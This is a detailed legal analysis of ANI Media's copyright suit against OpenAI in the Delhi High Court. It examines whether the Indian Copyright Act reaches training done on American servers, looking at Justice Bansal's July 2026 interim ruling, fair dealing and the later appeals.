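# Territoriality of copyright and OpenAI's overseas-server argument against ANI in the Delhi High Court

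## Three separate questions: which court, which law, and where the copying happened

ANI Media is an Indian news agency that sells its reporting to newspapers and other publishers. In November 2024 it sued OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, for copyright infringement in the Delhi High Court. ANI alleges that OpenAI took its articles from the web without a licence, using a crawler (a program that automatically requests web pages and saves them). It also alleges that OpenAI then stored the articles and trained its models in the United States, and that those models now answer questions from users in Delhi.

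ANI makes two claims against OpenAI. The training claim is that OpenAI infringed copyright by copying and storing ANI's articles to train its models. The output claim is that ChatGPT's answers reproduce those articles. OpenAI has long argued that nobody can accuse it of infringing copyright in India because it stores its data and trains its models elsewhere, as Bar and Bench reported in *ChatGPT data not stored in India, Copyright Act does not apply*. On 24 July 2026, in *ANI Media Pvt. Ltd. v. Open AI OPCO LLC* (2026), Justice Amit Bansal of the Delhi High Court rejected that argument but refused ANI an interim injunction, which would have restrained OpenAI until trial. His rejection of the argument was a prima facie finding, a provisional view that does not bind the court at trial, and in November OpenAI asked the court to overturn it.

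### Court, law and place

The overseas-server argument involves three questions. One is whether a court in Delhi has jurisdiction, the power to hear this suit. That depends on the links between Delhi and the parties or the events.

Another question is which country's law decides whether an act infringes (the applicable law). A court in Delhi will ordinarily apply the Indian Copyright Act, but under the principle of territoriality, a country's copyright law governs only acts done in that country. Discussions of the principle usually start with the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty. Using the Indian Act against something that happened wholly in Iowa would be extraterritorial application, which hardly anyone in this case defends.

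The answer to the second question therefore depends largely on the third, which is whether OpenAI did anything in India that the Act reserves to the copyright owner. Answering that requires facts, such as where a server is and which way the data travelled, and a legal judgment about which of the many things a computer does with an article count as copying it.

OpenAI therefore needs two premises. The first is that the Act governs only acts done in India. Justice Bansal accepts this, writing that there "can be no doubt" about it. The second is that no relevant act took place in India, and the parties disagree about this. ANI told Reuters that training starts with taking content from its website in India, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI asks Indian court to rule copyright law cannot cover overseas AI* (2026), which carried the Reuters story. ANI's claim is about where OpenAI acted,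 so it does not depend on applying Indian law to acts abroad.

The court, the applicable law and the place of copying need not all be in the same country. Suppose a company with its head office in Delhi sends an employee to New York, where the employee photocopies a whole novel by a Delhi author and leaves the copies in a filing cabinet there. The author can sue in Delhi, because the company carries on business there. But the only copying took place in New York, and if the Indian Act governs only acts done in India, the author has no claim under it. The author would have to rely on American copyright law, in Delhi if the court were willing to apply it, and otherwise in New York.

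Professor Arul George Scaria took much the same position on ANI's own suit. Scaria was one of two amici curiae, independent advisers whom the court appointed. In his view, the Delhi court has jurisdiction because ANI has its principal office in New Delhi and OpenAI offers its service there. But he sided with OpenAI on the law, reasoning that the entire training process happens abroad and that access to data from India does not bring it under the Indian Act. The other amicus, the advocate Adarsh Ramanujan, agreed that the court has jurisdiction but disagreed about the effect of the overseas servers. He wanted the court to consider the whole process, including the access to data in India and its transmission out of the country.

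A Munich court also had to separate these questions when, a week after the Delhi ruling, it decided a suit by GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for composers, against the American AI music company Suno. GEMA claimed infringement in Germany under German law and in the United States under American law, and the court heard both claims, according to Transnational Litigation Blog's *German Court Decides U.S. Copyright Claims*. The precedent is narrow. According to Reed Smith's *GEMA notches a second transatlantic AI copyright win in Germany* (2026), only collecting societies can bring claims over American acts to a German court in this way, the claims must be linked to a German case, and the judgment is not final.

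Some of the confusion about the Delhi case began in court. When the court framed the issues in November 2024, the fourth was only whether Indian courts had "jurisdiction to entertain the present lawsuit", given that the servers were in the United States. That issue came to include the question of which law applied, and Justice Bansal had to split it in two before he could answer it. OpenAI's counsel and the judge added to the confusion by using "jurisdiction" to mean the reach of a statute. Counsel argued that the Act was never meant to have "extra-territorial jurisdiction", and the judge writes of the Act's jurisdiction.

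Commentators differ on whether to separate the court's power from the Act's reach. AZB & Partners' *Copyright Puts AI on Trial* (2026), a law firm's note, treats them as two questions and says the second remains open for trial as far as it concerns all aspects of training abroad. Chambers' *Delhi High Courts ANI v OpenAI Shaping AI Copyright Law in India* presents the whole objection as one of territorial jurisdiction. Intepat's *ANI vs OpenAI Judgment*, from another firm, warns that merging the judgment's separate questions is the most common error in the coverage. Yet its own summary table covers whether the court could hear the dispute but not whether the Act governs training abroad, which it discusses only later. *Llama in India*, a post on the law blog TechnoLlama, observes that the dispute was over what followed from the training having happened in the United States, which nobody contested.

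The difference affects what OpenAI stands to gain. If OpenAI wins on the point it has raised, the Delhi court could still hear ANI's case, including the output claim, but ANI could no longer base its training claim on the Indian Act. Reuters instead presents the case as a question of whether publishers can sue where people use chatbots or only where companies build them, and says a win for OpenAI could leave Indian publishers unable to challenge offshore training in Indian courts. The practical result for ANI might be nearly as bad as that, since Justice Bansal decided the case under the Indian Act alone and did not consider whether he could apply American law to the training instead.

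### The provisions

Section 14 of the Copyright Act, 1957 defines copyright as a list of acts that only the owner may do or authorise. For a literary work such as a news article, the first, in Section 14(a)(i), is reproduction. In the text published by WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, this right covers copies in any material form and expressly extends to "the storing of it" electronically, whatever the medium. Parliament added the storage wording in 1994. Justice Bansal read it to cover both temporary and permanent storage, so on that reading a company that deletes an article after training has still stored it.

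The list also includes communicating a work to the public, which is relevant to the output claim. It does not include reading a work, and OpenAI's counsel stressed that there is no exclusive right to "use" one either. So on the third question, a training step helps ANI only if it amounts to something on the list.

Under Section 51, a person infringes the exclusive rights listed in Section 14 if, without a licence, he or she "does anything, the exclusive right to do which" belongs to the owner. On Justice Bansal's reading, the person's purpose is irrelevant at this stage. Neither Section 14 nor this limb of Section 51 specifies where the act must happen, and OpenAI's counsel looked for the territorial limit in Section 1(2), under which the Act "extends to the whole of India".

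Section 52 lists acts that do not infringe. Section 52(1)(a) permits fair dealing with a work for "private or personal use, including research", for criticism or review, and for reporting current events. OpenAI relies on the first of these purposes. An Explanation to the clause extends the protection to storing a work electronically for any of them. Section 52(1)(b) excuses "transient or incidental" storage that is purely part of the technical process of transmitting a work electronically or communicating it to the public. Ramanujan argued that copies made for training do not qualify as such storage.

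Fair dealing under Section 52 is relevant only if the Indian Act applies. In July, OpenAI won on the training claim through an exception in that Act, although it said the Act did not govern its training.

Section 62(2) of the Copyright Act allows a copyright owner to sue for infringement where the owner lives or carries on business. For ANI that is Delhi, which OpenAI did not contest. Section 20 of the Code of Civil Procedure, the general rule for civil suits, is based on where the defendant is and where the events happened. According to the text on Indian Kanoon, *Section 20 in The Code of Civil Procedure, 1908*, a plaintiff may sue where the defendant "actually and voluntarily resides, or carries on business, or personally works for gain". If there are several defendants, only one needs to meet this test, provided the court gives leave or the others acquiesce. The plaintiff may also sue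 where "the cause of action, wholly or in part, arises". The cause of action is the set of facts the plaintiff must prove to win. A corporation's place of business is its sole or principal office in India, or a subordinate office if the cause of action arose there.

None of this determines which law governs the claim. Section 20 is listed under the heading "Place of suing" in the Code's table of contents on India Code, the government's database of statutes, and the heading fairly describes what the section does.

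Place does come into Section 20, though, and I suspect this is one reason the questions are so easy to confuse.

ANI needed only part of its cause of action to arise in Delhi, and it could point to the answers ChatGPT gave there. OpenAI replied that ANI had joined two causes of action in one suit and had to establish jurisdiction for each, so answers received in Delhi could not give the court jurisdiction over training done in America. That argument does not apply under Section 62(2), which bases jurisdiction on where the owner is, not where anything happened. OpenAI also objected that ChatGPT's terms of use require disputes to be heard in San Francisco courts, but this concerns only which court hears the case.

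### From web page to chatbot answer

The third question needs a list of the things that happen to an article. Justice Bansal described how developers build a language model, relying on the submissions and on general technical knowledge. With the network traffic added at the start, the order is:

1. Request: the crawler sends a message to the web server that holds the article, asking for the page.
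2. Transmission: the server sends the page back as a stream of small packets, which pass from network to network until they reach the crawler.
3. Receipt and storage: the crawler's computer reassembles the packets and saves the text, which joins a collection of hundreds of billions of words known as raw data.
4. Cleaning and tokenising: software filters out poor, harmful or personal material, cuts the remaining text into short pieces called tokens and gives each piece a number.
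5. Training: the model predicts missing words in the text over and over, and after each comparison with the original the software adjusts the model's internal values to make the next prediction better.
6. Deployment: the developer puts the finished model on the servers that will run it and opens the service to users.
7. Answering a user: someone types a prompt, and the model builds a reply token by token, drawing each from the probable continuations of the text so far.

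Before deploying a model, developers usually train it further on sample instructions and good responses, which teaches it to answer questions and avoid harmful replies. OpenAI says the finished model neither stores the articles nor goes back to them. ANI replies that models memorise some of what they process and can reproduce it. The judge left that dispute for trial.

The computer that first requested a given ANI article may have belonged to someone other than OpenAI, and the server that supplied it may not have been ANI's. Developers usually take web text from collections such as Common Crawl, a public archive of crawled pages, and ANI told the court that its work also appears on its subscribers' websites. The evidence so far does not settle either point for any particular article. Intepat points out that ANI did not show that any of the articles it listed had been used in training, and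 that the court examined the training claim because OpenAI admitted storing ANI's works at least temporarily.

An article can also reach a user without having been in the training data. In retrieval-augmented generation, the system fetches outside material, such as a current web page, in response to a prompt and uses it to write the answer. The request, transmission and receipt then happen when the user asks the question. ANI's complaint listed fourteen articles, all from August or September 2024, while the training data for GPT-4o, the most recent model at issue, ended in April 2024. The judge thought ChatGPT had probably found the articles by live search.

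## The July 2026 ruling: one chain from an Indian website to an American server

### From first hearing to judgment

ANI's suit, CS(COMM) 1028/2024, first came before Justice Bansal on 19 November 2024. The Delhi High Court's order of that day, *ANI Media Pvt Ltd versus Open AI Inc & Anr* (2024), lists OpenAI Inc and one other defendant, whereas the judgment lists only OpenAI OpCo LLC. LiveLaw's *Delhi High Court Issues Summons In ANI's Copyright Infringement Suit* reports that the judge declined to grant an immediate injunction and said the issue was complex and needed a detailed hearing.

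The judge framed four issues and appointed two amici, Ramanujan and Scaria. The first issue was whether OpenAI infringes by storing ANI's articles to train ChatGPT, and the second was whether it infringes by using them to answer users. The third was whether Section 52 of the Copyright Act protects OpenAI's use of the articles. The fourth was whether Indian courts have jurisdiction, given that OpenAI's servers are in the United States.

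Six organisations later asked to intervene, and on 4 July 2025 he allowed them to argue only the legal issues. The Federation of Indian Publishers, the Digital News Publishers Association and the Indian Music Industry, which represents record producers, supported ANI. Flux Labs AI, a start-up, and two think tanks, IGAP Project and Broadband India Forum, supported OpenAI. The hearings took 21 days over more than a year. On 27 March 2026 the amici finished their closing arguments and the Delhi High Court (2026) reserved judgment.

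The judgment (2026:DHC:5900) is 135 pages long, and fewer than three pages deal with whether the Indian Act applies to training done in America. On 27 July, Justice Bansal of the Delhi High Court issued a short order, also titled *ANI Media Pvt. Ltd. versus Open AI Opco LLC* (2026). It corrected the name of an American case in paragraph 80 of the judgment but didn't change the territorial reasoning.

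### The arguments about the servers

By April 2025, OpenAI had told the court that it stored its training data and trained its models outside India, according to Asia IP's *OpenAI* (2025). ANI's side relied on *Banyan Tree*, a Delhi decision on when a court can hear a case against a website that seeks local customers. OpenAI's senior counsel, Amit Sibal, replied that its test could not apply to events outside India.

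ANI's counsel, Sidhant Kumar, answered that the location of the servers did not matter, because ANI could sue at home under Section 62(2). He added that OpenAI runs an interactive website, collects subscription fees from people in Delhi and advertises in India. He also said that OpenAI's contract with its users could not take away ANI's statutory right to sue.

These are good answers to an objection about jurisdiction, but they do little to show that an Indian statute governs copying in America. In the judge's summary of his case, Kumar came closest by asserting that the infringing activities had taken place within the court's area. The summary does not identify those activities.

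The intervenors on ANI's side made similar arguments. The Digital News Publishers Association said that OpenAI takes works first published in India and makes them available to attract Indian users, so at least part of the cause of action arises in Delhi. The music industry pointed to OpenAI's paying subscribers there, and the publishers' federation pointed to the answers those subscribers receive. These arguments all concern the court's power to hear the case. The judgment records no submission on the foreign servers from the three intervenors on OpenAI's side.

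The argument that defeated OpenAI seems to have come from Ramanujan rather than ANI. Ramanujan had urged the court to look at the whole process, and Justice Bansal adopted something very close to that view. Scaria, who sided with OpenAI on this point, noted that Getty Images had not pressed its training claim in England because the training took place elsewhere. Justice Bansal did not reply to Scaria in his reasoning.

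### The reasoning in paragraphs 51 to 55

The Delhi High Court first found that it had jurisdiction, which took four short paragraphs. It then turned to the reach of the Act.

In paragraph 51 Justice Bansal describes the storage of ANI's works on American servers as "a terminal step in the chain of events". The chain begins with access to the works from India, continues with their transmission abroad and ends with the storage. He agrees with OpenAI that the Act has no force outside India, but he sees nothing in it that obliges him to "sever the chain of events" and look at the storage alone.

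He also argues that if OpenAI were right, infringers could evade Indian copyright law by moving the last link of the chain to servers abroad. He cites two earlier Delhi decisions in support: *Blueberry Books*, in which Amazon had argued that any infringement took place in America, and *Neetu Singh v. Telegram*, in which the data sat on servers in Singapore.

Paragraph 54 adds a separate ground. In the judge's view, OpenAI's scraping and training "cannot be entirely divorced from the output claim", because that claim is based on the training and the output appears in Delhi. He was therefore "not inclined to separate the two causes of action". Paragraph 55 then states the conclusion in very cautious wording, discussed below.

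### Which restricted act happened in India

Paragraph 51 connects only the access and transmission steps with India, and neither is clearly among the acts that Section 14 reserves to the copyright owner. Copyright does not let an owner stop people from opening a web page or requesting one from a server.

Transmission looks more promising, because the copyright owner has the exclusive right to communicate a work to the public. Section 2(ff) of the Act defines this as making a work available for the public to see, hear or otherwise enjoy. But a page sent to OpenAI's crawler goes to one company's computer, and the judge found that nobody outside the company can see what it stores there. The sender is also whoever runs the web server, which would be ANI or one of its subscribers, and ANI can hardly sue OpenAI for a transmission ANI made itself.

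More than sixty pages later, when he reaches the training claim, Justice Bansal clearly identifies storage as the act that engages ANI's rights. It is the only restricted act he identifies in that claim. But OpenAI's storage, the last step in the chain, took place in the United States, and he accepts that the Act does not apply there.

The remark about severing the chain does not close this gap. OpenAI can acknowledge the earlier steps, because its case depends only on their not being infringement. If the Delhi company's employee in the earlier example had bought the novel in Delhi and flown with it to New York to photocopy it, the chain of events would begin in India, but the photocopying would still have happened in New York.

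Even the first link is uncertain. "Access of copyrighted works from India" could mean that someone in India opened the pages, or that a machine elsewhere opened pages stored in India. Justice Bansal made no finding about where the crawler ran or where the server that supplied ANI's articles was located. A Delhi publisher can host its website on a server in Singapore or Virginia. If ANI did, the articles may have reached OpenAI without passing through India, in which case no link in the chain would be in India.

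He also wrote in paragraph 202 that there was "no factual foundation in the plaint" (ANI's written claim) for finding infringement on the training claim. The chain in paragraph 51 therefore describes how crawling works in general, and nobody has yet traced a particular ANI article through these steps.

A better version of the argument, which the judge did not set out, treats reproduction as a process that starts when the web server reads out the text and ends when the crawler saves it. If the server is in India, one could say that OpenAI begins making its copy there and finishes it in America, much as a fax machine in Delhi can produce a page in Iowa. Section 14 does not say that the whole of a reproduction must take place in India. ANI would then have part of a restricted act in India, which the chain in paragraph 51 lacks.

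This argument also has problems. A person in Delhi feeds the page into the fax machine, whereas OpenAI may have had nobody and nothing in India when its crawler sent the request. The judge also relied on words Parliament added in 1994, which refer to "storing" a work in a medium, and storing presumably happens where the medium is. The argument might still succeed, but it would need evidence about who fetched which article, and from where.

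### The fear of evasion

The evasion argument is the most intuitively persuasive part of paragraph 51. If the location of the server alone decided which country's law applied, whoever did the copying could choose the law by choosing where to store the copies. A company with all its staff and customers in Delhi could rent servers in Oregon, copy every Indian newspaper onto them and say that it had done nothing in India.

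But the argument is circular, because people evade Indian copyright law only if that law would otherwise govern what they do, and whether it governs OpenAI's training is the point in dispute. Evasion also doesn't describe OpenAI's conduct very well. OpenAI is an American company that trains its models in America, and the judge made no finding that it had moved anything out of India to escape the Act.

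American copyright law applies to copying in the United States, though ANI might well do worse there. Justice Bansal quotes two Californian rulings, *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*, whose judges called training a transformative use, which counts in a developer's favour under American law. A weaker remedy would disadvantage ANI, but it is different from having no remedy, which worried the court in the Telegram case.

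The reasoning could also extend the Indian Act to ordinary copying abroad. Suppose a student in Toronto opens a story on ANI's website and saves it to a laptop. The student has accessed the work from India, the text has travelled abroad and the laptop has stored it, which are all the steps in Justice Bansal's chain. Nothing in paragraph 51 explains why the Indian Act would not govern the saved copy.

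Other countries could apply the same reasoning to Indian companies. Justice Bansal mentions Sarvam AI, an Indian developer that launched a language model in February 2026, as a sign of India's progress. Under the reasoning in paragraph 51, a company like Sarvam would have to comply with the copyright law of every country whose websites it had crawled. That is hard to reconcile with his refusal of an injunction partly to protect Indian developers.

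He could avoid these results by requiring some further connection with India, such as a business aimed at Indian customers, which OpenAI has and the student does not. He does not mention that business in paragraph 51, and elsewhere in his territorial analysis he uses OpenAI's Indian customers only to support the court's jurisdiction. In paragraph 54 he emphasizes answers that appear in Delhi, which may be an attempt to supply the missing connection.

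### Joining the training to the answers

Andres Guadamuz, a specialist in AI and copyright who writes TechnoLlama, admired most of the judgment but called its treatment of territory the only part he found "dubious". He has long argued that training and outputs are separate acts. Merging them into one chain of events, he wrote, "does exactly what the extraterritoriality limit is meant to prevent". An answer displayed in Delhi is a local event, but if it brings everything that led up to it under Indian law, the Indian Act ends up governing copying in America.

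Guadamuz slightly misdescribes the judgment. The chain in paragraph 51 ends with storage and does not include outputs, which the court adds in paragraph 54 as a further ground. If he is right, his argument answers paragraph 54, but paragraph 51 still needs a separate answer.

The best reply to him is that splitting the suit could mean proving the same facts twice, perhaps on two continents. If ANI shows at trial that ChatGPT can recite an ANI article from memory, the training must have left something of that article in the model, and the facts about how OpenAI trained it would also help to decide the output claim. Justice Bansal left the dispute over memorisation for trial, and "not inclined to separate" sounds like a decision about case management.

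This is a good reason to hear the two claims together, but it doesn't justify judging both under one country's law. The Delhi court could take evidence on everything OpenAI did in America and still apply the Indian Act only to what reached users in Delhi.

A later finding makes paragraph 54 look even weaker. In paragraph 54 the judge says that the output claim is based on the training, but in paragraph 83 he says that the answers ANI complained of "could not have been produced on account of training", because ANI published the articles after the training had ended.

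ANI's example in court was an interview with the mother of Neeraj Chopra, an Indian javelin thrower. ANI asked ChatGPT what she had told the media about the Pakistani gold medallist, and then asked it to try to give her exact words. The judge found that the second answer matched ANI's text only in part of a quotation, and he thought she owned the copyright in her words. He saw no substantial similarity overall, and the output claim failed for the purposes of the interim application.

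The answers before the court, then, neither came from the training nor infringed ANI's copyright. ANI does allege that ChatGPT repeats what it learned in training, and courts normally decide jurisdiction from what the plaintiff alleges. The output claim also survives for trial. But the allegation is a weaker basis for applying the Indian Act to storage in America. Even if ANI won its output claim, it would have proved that the answers infringed in Delhi, and the training copies would still be in the United States.

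Justice Bansal applied the Indian Act to the training and found for OpenAI under it. He provisionally held that the storage was fair dealing under Section 52(1)(a), because it had a permitted purpose and was fair. On the purpose, he held that a company's use can be "private" even if its motive is commercial, and that "research" now includes machine learning. On fairness, he found that OpenAI had used the articles only for training, that ChatGPT's answers would not replace ANI's reports in the market and that the technology served the public. His other reasons for refusing the injunction were that ANI could have blocked OpenAI's crawler, that its October 2024 offer of a licence to OpenAI for $7.5 million suggested money could compensate it, and that an injunction would harm Indian AI developers and millions of ChatGPT users in India.

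This result is in some tension with paragraph 54. The judge linked the training to the answers when deciding whether the Act applied, but separated them when deciding whether the exception applied. Ramanujan had argued that OpenAI's use could not be private, since the public receives what the training produces. The judge replied that training is "completely an internal process" and that OpenAI never gives anyone the stored articles.

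Strictly speaking, the judge can join training and answers on territory but separate them on fair dealing, because whether a use is private may depend on who can see the copies, while the link between the two claims does not. The parties have been more consistent than he was, since OpenAI separates training from answers on both points and ANI's side joins them on both. If the court at trial takes the same approach to both points, separating training from answers would strengthen OpenAI's territorial argument, and joining them would weaken its fair dealing defence.

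### Whether the ruling covers the training at all

Commentators disagree about what Justice Bansal applied the Act to. Guadamuz understood him to hold that it could apply "to the output phase", and thought he took the outputs first because they were the main thing that happened in India. Conventus Law's summary of the judgment, *ANI v Open AI*, describes the same passage as rejecting OpenAI's objection to the training claim.

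The judgment's text supports Conventus Law's reading. The heading above paragraph 49 concerns whether the Act would apply "in relation to training claim", and the relevant half of paragraph 55 is about "the alleged infringement on account of training". The judgment records no argument from OpenAI that answers given in Delhi fall outside the Indian Act. OpenAI's only objection to that part of the suit under the fourth issue was that ChatGPT's terms of use require disputes to be resolved in San Francisco.

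The judge also said he considered the outputs before the training because they had a "broader bearing" on the remaining issues. He spent some forty pages testing the training copies against Sections 14, 51 and 52, which would have been pointless if he thought the Act covered only the outputs.

### How little paragraph 55 decides

Justice Bansal applied the Indian Act to the training but did not hold that it applies. In paragraph 55 he writes that "it cannot be said at this stage" that the court lacks territorial jurisdiction, or that the alleged infringement through training "would involve extra-territorial application of the Indian Copyright Act". He has declined to accept OpenAI's objection for now, but he has not found that OpenAI did a restricted act in India, or decided which act that would be.

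In paragraph 48 the judge writes "I hold" that the court would have jurisdiction, though only on a prima facie basis. But he uses no such words about the reach of the Act. Intepat also remarks on how carefully he worded the conclusion.

In paragraph 51, the judge more bluntly calls OpenAI's argument "untenable", again on a prima facie view, and anyone defending the ruling would do better to quote that paragraph. But in paragraph 274 he adds that his observations have no bearing on the final outcome of the suit, so the trial court is free to decide the other way. AZB & Partners are right to treat the Act's application to overseas training as unsettled.

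Justice Bansal would have refused ANI an injunction whether or not he accepted OpenAI's territorial argument. If he had accepted the argument, the training claim would have failed because the Indian Act did not govern it. He rejected the argument, and the claim failed under Section 52 instead.

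## OpenAI's November 2026 filing and ANI's answer

### ANI's appeal

ANI went back to court first, and by 7 September 2026 it had appealed against the refusal of an injunction, according to Jha's *ANI files appeal before Delhi HC challenging denial of interim relief*. Such an appeal goes to a Division Bench, two High Court judges sitting together. Business Standard's *Delhi HC to hear ANI's copyright appeal against OpenAI on September 14* (2026) reported that the court had postponed the first hearing from 8 to 14 September. On 15 September Justices Avneesh Jhingan and Manmeet Pritam Singh Arora issued notice, formally calling on OpenAI to respond, and set the next hearing for 5 December, according to Business Standard's *Delhi High Court seeks OpenAI reply on ANI challenge to copyright ruling* (2026).

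The reported grounds all concern fair dealing and the harm an injunction would do. None concerns the foreign servers, an issue ANI won in the July ruling. Srivastava (2026), in *Delhi HC seeks OpenAI reply on ANI plea to temporarily restrain ChatGPT*, reports that ANI's main point is that Section 52 contains a closed list of purposes. Before an Indian court can excuse a use as fair, the use must fit one of the purposes that Parliament named, whereas an American court can excuse any use it finds fair. ANI says Justice Bansal stretched "private or personal use, including research" to cover large-scale commercial exploitation.

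ANI also points out that OpenAI pays publishers such as the Financial Times for news content, and questions why it would need those licences if training is fair dealing. The payments give ANI's argument some support, but a licence can buy other things, such as the right to display articles in answers or a reliable feed of new ones. ANI says the licences cover training as well as distribution.

In another ground, ANI challenges the single judge's finding that an injunction would hurt AI development. OpenAI had told him that ANI's articles were a minuscule part of its training data, and ANI argues in effect that OpenAI could manage without such a small share. This argument works well for future models but less well for existing ones, because ANI itself argued before the Delhi High Court that nobody can remove an article from a model after training. An order to stop using ANI's work might therefore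 require OpenAI to withdraw an existing model.

### The filing of 21 November

OpenAI filed its challenge while ANI's appeal was pending. Nearly everything public about the filing comes from a Reuters story of 30 November, which The Express Tribune carried. The story quotes one sentence of the filing and paraphrases the rest, so some of the argument is available only in Reuters' words. Reuters owns 26% of ANI, though it says it has no involvement in the agency's business practices or operations. OpenAI did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment.

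Reuters calls the challenge an appeal, but no report says whether it is a separate appeal or a cross-objection, an objection the respondent raises within the other party's appeal. The dates suggest a cross-objection. Section 13 of the Commercial Courts Act, 2015 gives a party 60 days to appeal, and OpenAI filed 120 days after the ruling. The court was also due to hear the challenge on 5 December, the date it had already fixed for ANI's appeal. As of 6 December, no news outlet had reported whether that hearing took place.

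### The argument in three premises

Put in order, OpenAI's argument is:

1. The acts that make up the training claim all took place outside India.
2. Accessing an article is not an act that the Copyright Act reserves to the owner, so access from India does not infringe.
3. The Act does not govern acts done outside India.

If the three premises hold, the training claim fails under the Indian Act, whatever Section 52 permits. Justice Bansal already accepts the third, and the dispute is about the other two.

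OpenAI states the first premise as "The training claim admittedly concerns acts occurring entirely outside the territory of India." "Admittedly" is an overstatement, because ANI disputes that everything in the training claim happened abroad, though it does not seem to dispute that OpenAI's servers are in the United States. ANI's counsel also told the single judge that the infringing activities alleged in the plaint had taken place within the Delhi court's area. That helps ANI less on the training claim, because the activities the judge named in that connection were ChatGPT's answers, which belong to the output claim.

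The two sides also describe the training claim differently. OpenAI's counsel told the Delhi High Court that the claim concerns the use of publicly available data on servers outside India to train the models. He did not mention the copying. His description starts when the articles are already on the servers, and if the claim starts there, the first premise is true almost by definition. ANI starts earlier, and told Reuters that training begins with taking content from its website in India.

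ANI also said the appeal would test whether "a corporation earning billions of dollars" could rely on the fair dealing exception for private use and research. That may be a good point about Section 52, but OpenAI's earnings don't affect where it copied anything.

### Does ANI need access to be an infringement?

OpenAI is right that nobody needs a licence to open a news story, but this second premise alone doesn't rebut ANI's case. Justice Bansal used access only to connect the storage with India, so ANI doesn't have to argue that access itself requires a licence.

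ANI needs an act of copying and a reason to place at least part of that act in India. Access might supply the reason even if the access itself is lawful. If someone walks into a library in Delhi and photocopies a book, walking in doesn't infringe copyright, but it shows where the photocopying happened.

A crawler makes this harder for ANI because nobody physically goes to where the text is held. The crawler may be running in Iowa when it requests a page, and the web server sends the page there. Access in that sense shows where the text came from, not where it was copied. OpenAI's second premise is much stronger on those facts. If access is the only link to India, and access is free to everyone, it is hard to see how it could bring copying in another country under Indian law.

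Still, "merely accessing", Reuters' paraphrase of OpenAI, is an odd description of what a crawler does. A person can read a page and leave only a temporary copy in the browser, whereas a crawler saves what it receives. The Federation of Indian Publishers told the single judge that OpenAI admits making copies when it collects web text and compiles it into training sets. Ramanujan also argued that collecting and storing the data amounts to reproduction. On that view, OpenAI made its first copy of an article before training began, and the location of the training does not settle where it made that copy.

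The location of the crawler may therefore matter more than anything the parties have argued so far. If OpenAI, or a contractor working for it, ran the crawler on a rented machine in Mumbai, it stored ANI's articles in India, and the first premise would be false even if the files were immediately sent to America. If the crawler ran in America and collected the articles from a server in India, ANI could argue only that part of the copying happened in India. If the crawler and the server were both abroad, no part of the copying would have happened in India.

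ANI may hold some of the evidence itself. Web servers commonly log the network address behind each request, which shows roughly where the requesting machine is. The law firm CMS's case tracker, *ANI Media Pvt Ltd v. OpenAI OpCo LLC*, records that OpenAI stopped crawling ANI's domain after ANI sought a block in October 2024, which suggests that OpenAI's crawler had been visiting the site.

The phrase "website in India" also needs evidence. It could mean that the publisher, its readers or the server holding the pages is in India, but only the server's location helps establish where the copying took place. Many large websites use a content delivery network, which keeps copies of pages on servers around the world and sends each visitor a copy from a nearby one. If ANI used one, a crawler in Iowa probably received the article from a server in the United States.

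### Whose act is the transmission?

OpenAI's filing apparently also addresses transmission. According to the Chinese news site Ifeng's summary of the Reuters report, OpenAI argues that accessing and transmitting public content from India does not mean the training took place there. That is correct, but it leaves open whether the transmission could infringe on its own.

The publisher's server sends the page and the crawler only receives it, so ANI would have to attribute the sending to OpenAI. A web server sends a page automatically when it receives a request. A customer who presses the button on a shop's photocopier makes the copy, although the shop owns the machine, and the same might be said of someone who sends a request to a server. To respond, the server typically reads the article into its working memory and splits it into packets. If the server is in India, those temporary copies are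 made there, and on this view OpenAI makes them.

The exception in Section 52(1)(b) for transient or incidental storage is a problem for the photocopier argument. Ramanujan may well be right that training copies fall outside the exception, but a copy held for a moment in the sending server's memory seems to be the kind Parliament meant to excuse. The argument would also mean that everyone who reads ANI's home page makes the same temporary copies, and readers are not generally thought to need an exception to avoid infringing.

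If the server was in India and the crawler in the United States, the only complete copies in India would be the publisher's own and some temporary ones that are exempt under the Act. ANI could then argue only that a single reproduction began in India and ended in the United States. The success of that argument depends on how courts treat acts that cross a border.

### Why the winner is challenging the ruling

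OpenAI obtained the order it wanted in July, but it defeated the training claim only on fair dealing under Section 52, a finding ANI is challenging on appeal. If the Division Bench agrees with ANI, OpenAI will need another answer to the training claim. The territorial objection would defeat that claim however the bench reads Section 52.

In July, OpenAI also argued that storing text to extract grammar and patterns is only an intermediate step, and that the court should not read Section 14(a)(i) literally. Scaria supported this argument, saying that the section's words about storage describe a form of reproduction and give the owner no separate right over storage. Justice Bansal nevertheless held that storage engages the reproduction right. The reports of the November filing mention no challenge to that holding, although reversing it would defeat the training claim under Indian law wherever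 the servers are.

The July findings are provisional, but they could still influence the judge at trial. In *Myspace v. Super Cassettes Industries Ltd* (2016), an appeal against another interim copyright order, a Delhi High Court bench repeated a warning that labelling long reasoning "prima facie" hardly prevents "the imprint of such observations on the human mind". The judgment under appeal there was 132 pages long, and Justice Bansal's is 135. Publishers who sue other foreign developers in Delhi will almost certainly quote his reasoning on territory.

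### The rules that allow it

In India, a party can ordinarily appeal against an order, but not against its reasons alone. The July order refused ANI an injunction, and OpenAI does not dispute that result. But Order XLI Rule 22 of the Code of Civil Procedure lets the respondent to an appeal defend the result while arguing that the lower court should have decided a particular issue in its favour. The respondent may also file a cross-objection, and since Parliament amended the rule in 1976, even a respondent who won outright can file one against an adverse finding. Order XLIII Rule 2 extends these rules, as far as they fit, to appeals from orders such as the July one.

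OpenAI could therefore have raised the territorial point without filing a cross-objection. But the Supreme Court explained in *Banarsi v. Ram Phal* (2003) that a court can still decide a cross-objection if the other side withdraws its appeal. With a cross-objection on file, ANI could not protect the territorial finding by withdrawing its appeal.

The time limit is one month after the respondent receives notice of the hearing date, but the appeal court can extend it. The bench issued notice on 15 September, so OpenAI may have needed an extension to file on 21 November.

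### How closely the Division Bench will look

The leading authority on appeals of this kind is *Wander Ltd v. Antox India* (1990), in which the Supreme Court restored a single judge's refusal of an injunction in a trade mark dispute. The Court said an appeal court should not substitute its own discretion for the judge's. It can intervene if the judge acted arbitrarily, capriciously or perversely, or ignored the settled principles on interim injunctions. It should not overturn a conclusion the judge could reasonably have reached on the material, even if it would have decided differently.

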